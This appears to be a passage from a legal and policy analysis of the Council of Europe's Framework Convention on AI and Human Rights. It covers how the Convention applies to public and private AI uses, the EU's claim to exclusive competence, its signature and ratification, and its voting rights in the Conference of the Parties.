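If a city uses AI to decide who qualifies for housing benefit, point (a) applies because the city is a public authority, and the Convention covers the system in full. Applicants must be able to get enough information to contest a decision, and the authorities must assess the system's risks to human rights. The AI Act lists systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, so the city must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, and the developer must meet the Act's technical requirements.

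If the city hires a company to run the system, very little changes under the Convention, because the company is acting on the city's behalf and the public authorities remain responsible. The Act also covers benefit systems run for a public authority, and it places duties directly on the company. Cases are harder when the ties to government are looser. A private clinic that treats some patients at public expense might be acting on the state's behalf for those patients but not for the others, and Stoyanova expects disputes over such boundaries.

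A private bank that uses AI to score loan applicants exercises no public power, so only point (b) applies. In the EU, the declaration extends the Convention's principles to the bank through the AI Act, which treats the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk and requires the bank to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The American position made the most difference for a private company like this in a country that had chosen "other appropriate measures". If the bank opened a branch there, its customers might have only a voluntary code to rely on.

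If an intelligence agency uses AI to search intercepted messages for signs of a terrorist plot, the government need not apply the Convention to the search. The AI Act does not apply either if the tool serves only national security, even if a private company built it. The agency remains subject to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights. If the police later use the tool to investigate burglaries, both the Act and the Convention apply to that use. Neither applies if the army uses the tool to choose targets, because that is a matter of national defence.

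## Who acts for the EU: competence, signature and ratification

The 27 EU governments took part in the talks through their own seats at the Council of Europe, but none has signed the Convention; the EU signed in their place. The Commission had argued since August 2022 that joining the Convention was probably a matter for the EU alone. The EU Council fully accepted this two years later, but on conditions that gave the governments a large say in how the EU uses its membership.

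### The argument and its closest precedent

The case for the EU joining alone rests on the wording of Article 3(2) TFEU, "in so far as its conclusion may affect common rules or alter their scope". The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2024) applies this to the Convention in three steps:

1. The Convention covers the same actors and activities as EU law, above all the AI Act.
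2. Joining the Convention may therefore affect the EU's rules or alter their scope.
3. Only the EU, therefore, may commit itself to the Convention.

The Commission cites several Court of Justice rulings in support. The closest is Case C-114/12, *Commission v Council* (2014), which also concerned negotiations for a Council of Europe convention, on broadcasters' rights. The Council and the national governments had jointly decided in 2011 that the Commission would negotiate on EU matters and the Council's Presidency on matters for the member states. The Commission challenged the decision, and the Court annulled it because EU copyright law already covered most of the subject, which made the EU's competence exclusive.

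### How far the Convention overlaps with EU law

Under C-114/12, whoever claims exclusive competence has to compare the planned treaty with EU rules and show that the overlap is large, though it need not be complete. In a 2018 case on marine protection around Antarctica, which the 2024 proposal cites on another point, the Court rejected the Commission's claim to exclusive competence.

In 2022 neither the convention nor the AI Act was finished, so the Commission counted the draft Act as foreseeable EU law. It traced this approach to Opinion 1/03, a 2006 ruling on a treaty that determines which courts hear cross-border disputes. The Act's general shape was foreseeable, but many of its details were not, because Parliament had not yet voted on it. Relying on a draft was the weakest part of the Commission's argument, but this no longer mattered once the Act became law in June 2024.

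In its draft of the 2024 decision, the Commission described the Convention's scope as coinciding with that of the Act and other EU law. In the Council of the European Union's final text, *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024), ministers changed this to "coincide to a large extent" and added a list of other EU laws on discrimination, data protection, online platforms, political advertising and product safety. They also changed the description of the Act's rules from fully harmonised to "generally based on full harmonisation".

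The Council's wording is more accurate, because the Act does not cover everything in the Convention. For example, the Commission counts digital skills among the subjects the Act already covers, but the Act's duty on AI literacy concerns the staff of companies and public bodies that provide or use AI systems. The Convention asks parties to promote digital skills throughout the population, which is largely a matter for schools, and the member states run those.

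Low-risk systems are a bigger gap, because the Convention covers them more fully than the Act does. The Commission's side can reasonably answer that EU lawmakers left these systems lightly regulated partly so that they could circulate freely, and that a government promising other countries stricter rules would disturb that choice. Opinion 3/15 (2017), which the Commission also cites, gives this answer some support. EU copyright law had let each member state decide whether to allow copying for people with disabilities, but the Court still found that the EU alone could conclude the Marrakesh Treaty on books for blind people.

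National security would have been the most serious gap in the case for exclusive EU competence, because the EU cannot claim such competence over intelligence services. The Council reads the Convention as excluding national security entirely, which helps the case by removing the subject on which governments had the best claim to sign for themselves.

### Whether joining could affect EU rules

The words "may affect" are easily satisfied. The Court held in C-114/12 that member states may not make their own treaty commitments in an area that EU rules largely cover, even if the commitments do not contradict those rules. It wants EU rules to be applied uniformly. If Spain and Poland joined the Convention separately and told the Conference of the Parties different things about how much human oversight a benefits system needs, each might then apply the AI Act in line with its own statement. The Court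 saw a similar danger in Opinion 1/13 (2014), on whether member states could decide individually to accept new countries into a treaty on child abduction.

Under the disconnection clause, EU members would apply EU law among themselves. In Opinion 1/03, the Court rejected the argument that such a clause prevents a treaty from affecting EU rules, and treated it as a possible sign that the treaty does affect them. The clause that the Council requested to protect the AI Act therefore also supports the Commission's claim to exclusive competence.

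A better objection is that the Convention sets only a minimum. In Opinion 2/91 (1993), on a labour convention about chemicals at work, the Court found that a treaty does not affect EU rules where both set minimum standards, because a government can satisfy both by applying the stricter one. But the AI Act generally bars member states from imposing extra requirements on systems that comply with it, so a government that tightened its rules to satisfy the Convention could break EU law. The objection still has some force where the Act lets governments go further, as it does on worker protection and police use of facial recognition.

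### Whether only the EU may commit

Article 3(2) TFEU applies only "in so far as" a treaty affects EU rules, so a treaty can fall partly within the EU's exclusive competence and partly outside it. The EU and its member states often join such treaties together, as "mixed agreements". The Convention could have become one if the Council had found that, say, the provisions on digital skills fell within the member states' competence. Instead, the Council treated the whole Convention as falling within the EU's exclusive competence.

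Exclusive competence also does not prevent member states from joining. By default only the EU joins, but Article 2(1) TFEU allows it to empower member states to act in a field otherwise reserved to it. The Council used this option in 2024.

### The disagreement of November 2022

In the preamble to the 2022 mandate, the Council of the EU had accepted the core of the argument but had not said that it applied to the whole Convention. It therefore limited the mandate to matters within the EU's exclusive competence and provided for cooperation on anything else. It also named Article 114 TFEU as the legal basis.

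The Commission called the limit and the choice of legal basis "legally incorrect" in a statement of 16 November 2022, which the Council of the EU circulated with the draft decision. The Commission argued that an authorisation to negotiate requires only that the EU have some power in the field. It added that nobody can choose the precise legal basis until the content of the treaty is known, and that the Council cannot decide for the other parties what they will discuss.

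The Commission also wanted authority over everything within the EU's competence, including what it shares with the member states. It warned that the narrower wording could weaken the EU if other matters came up. For example, if another government had proposed an article on a subject where the EU shares competence but has few rules of its own, the Commission would have had no clear authority to negotiate on it. But the Commission also maintained that, judging by the zero draft, the entire Convention might fall within the EU's exclusive competence, in which case the limit would have excluded nothing.

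The Commission had a practical reason to want a broad authorisation, which would have let it speak on any article without first proving that the EU had exclusive competence over it. The governments wanted to keep control of areas outside the EU's exclusive competence, particularly national security, and they preserved their right to sign the treaty themselves. The dispute over Article 114 was probably about precedent, since the Commission chose that article in 2024, once it knew what the treaty contained. The Commission also reserved "all its rights", a standard way to keep a court challenge open.

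The limit gave the Commission a reason to argue that every article of the treaty fell under exclusive competence. If it had conceded that an article fell under shared competence, it would have given up its authority to negotiate that article. The governments may not have intended this effect.

### Signature in Vilnius

On 26 June 2024 the Commission proposed that the EU sign alone. By then the AI Act was law and the convention's final text let parties exclude national security, so the member states' governments had lost their two best arguments for becoming parties themselves. On 28 August the Council adopted Decision (EU) 2024/2218, finding that the EU had exclusive competence and that "only the Union should become a party".

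The EU signed eight days later, on 5 September 2024, at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. Eunews reported that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, signed for the EU. Irish Tech News lists the nine states that signed the same day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025) also lists Montenegro, evidently by mistake, because Montenegro signed two months later.

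Commission President Ursula von der Leyen celebrated the signature by announcing that the AI Act was going global. This was an exaggeration, since the other signatories had agreed to general principles and not to the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

Signing the Convention did not yet oblige the EU to apply it. Under general treaty law, a signatory that is still deciding whether to ratify a treaty need only avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

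### Ratification and entry into force

On 3 June 2025, nine months after the EU signed the convention, the Commission proposed concluding it. Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The Council could then decide by qualified majority, so no single government had a veto. A qualified majority normally means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

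The Council of the European Union adopted Decision (EU) 2026/1080 on 21 April 2026, repeating its 2024 finding on competence and approving two declarations, one on private companies and one applying the Convention to the territories where the EU treaties apply. The EU ratified the Convention on 15 May during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026), almost three and a half years after the mandate.

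The Convention is not yet in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database page, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified. The Convention needs five ratifications and then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so it could not enter into force before 1 February 2027.

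The EU's decision to join alone has made this threshold harder to reach. Three of the five ratifications must come from members of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification does not count towards those three, and its 27 member states cannot provide them, so all three must come from the other 19 members, 15 of which have signed.

### What the member states got in return

The Commission's draft of the 2024 decision had five recitals. The Council added four, and the concessions to the governments are all in them:

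- The EU will try to obtain 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state.
- If it fails, the Commission should propose letting the member states join the Convention alongside the EU.
- Each member state may send one representative to the Conference as part of the EU delegation.
- The Council should help to form every EU position there, "whatever its nature".
- The Commission should not discuss national security at the Conference.

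The Council also declared that the division of competence in any future treaty or amendment to this one would need its own assessment, evidently because the governments did not want the Convention to set a precedent.

The recital's promise about positions goes further than Article 218(9) TFEU, which requires a Council decision on the EU's position only when a treaty body is about to adopt an act with legal effects, such as its rules of procedure. The recital also covers positions on non-binding matters, such as a recommendation on how to interpret the Convention, and much of the Conference's work will probably be non-binding.

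Recitals do not bind the Commission as articles do, but ignoring these would be awkward for it. The Commission copied them into its own 2025 proposal, where it wrote that it "will" make the fallback proposal if necessary.

The condition on national security leaves an odd gap if another party raises the subject at the Conference. The Commission is not allowed to take a position on it, and the member states' governments, which have sole responsibility for it, will be present only as members of the EU delegation.

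### One vote or 27

The Conference of the Parties will consider amendments to the Convention and make recommendations on how to interpret and apply it. It has to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within 12 months of the Convention's entry into force, so any party can refuse the EU its 27 votes. The table shows how much those votes would matter in the smallest possible Conference and in one that all 21 current signatories have joined, assuming that every other party has one vote.

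| Parties | EU votes | Total votes | EU share | Votes the EU needs from others for a simple majority | Votes the EU needs from others for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 27 | 31 | 87% | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | 1 | 21 | 5% | 10 | 13 |
| 21 | 27 | 47 | 57% | 0 | 5 |

With one vote in the Conference, the EU would have the same voting power as San Marino. The Council justifies the figure of 27 votes by the EU's weight in the Council of Europe, where EU member states hold 27 of 46 seats, or 59%. The EU would have nearly the same share of votes in the Conference if all the current signatories joined, and the 20 others could not reach a two-thirds majority without it. But until at least 27 other parties had joined, the EU could win any simple majority vote alone, which gives the other parties an obvious reason to resist the proposal. The number of votes would matter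 less if the Conference decided most things by consensus.

The request is also unusual. Many treaties give the EU one vote for each member state that is a party, and do not let the EU and its members both vote on the same question. That rule would not let the EU claim 27 votes under a treaty that none of its members had joined.

This explains the fallback. If all 27 member states joined, the EU side would have 27 of the 47 votes under the usual rule, whether the Commission cast them together or the governments cast them individually. Because the EU would still have exclusive competence, the governments would have to vote for a common EU position. However, they would be parties in their own right, and the disconnection clause would then have member states to apply to.

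The member states would need time to join, because the EU would first have to empower them and each would then have to complete its own procedures. A government that would like its own place at the Conference also has little reason to regret the EU failing to get its 27 votes. But this fallback cannot help the Convention enter into force, because the talks on voting rules that would trigger it begin only after the Convention has done so.
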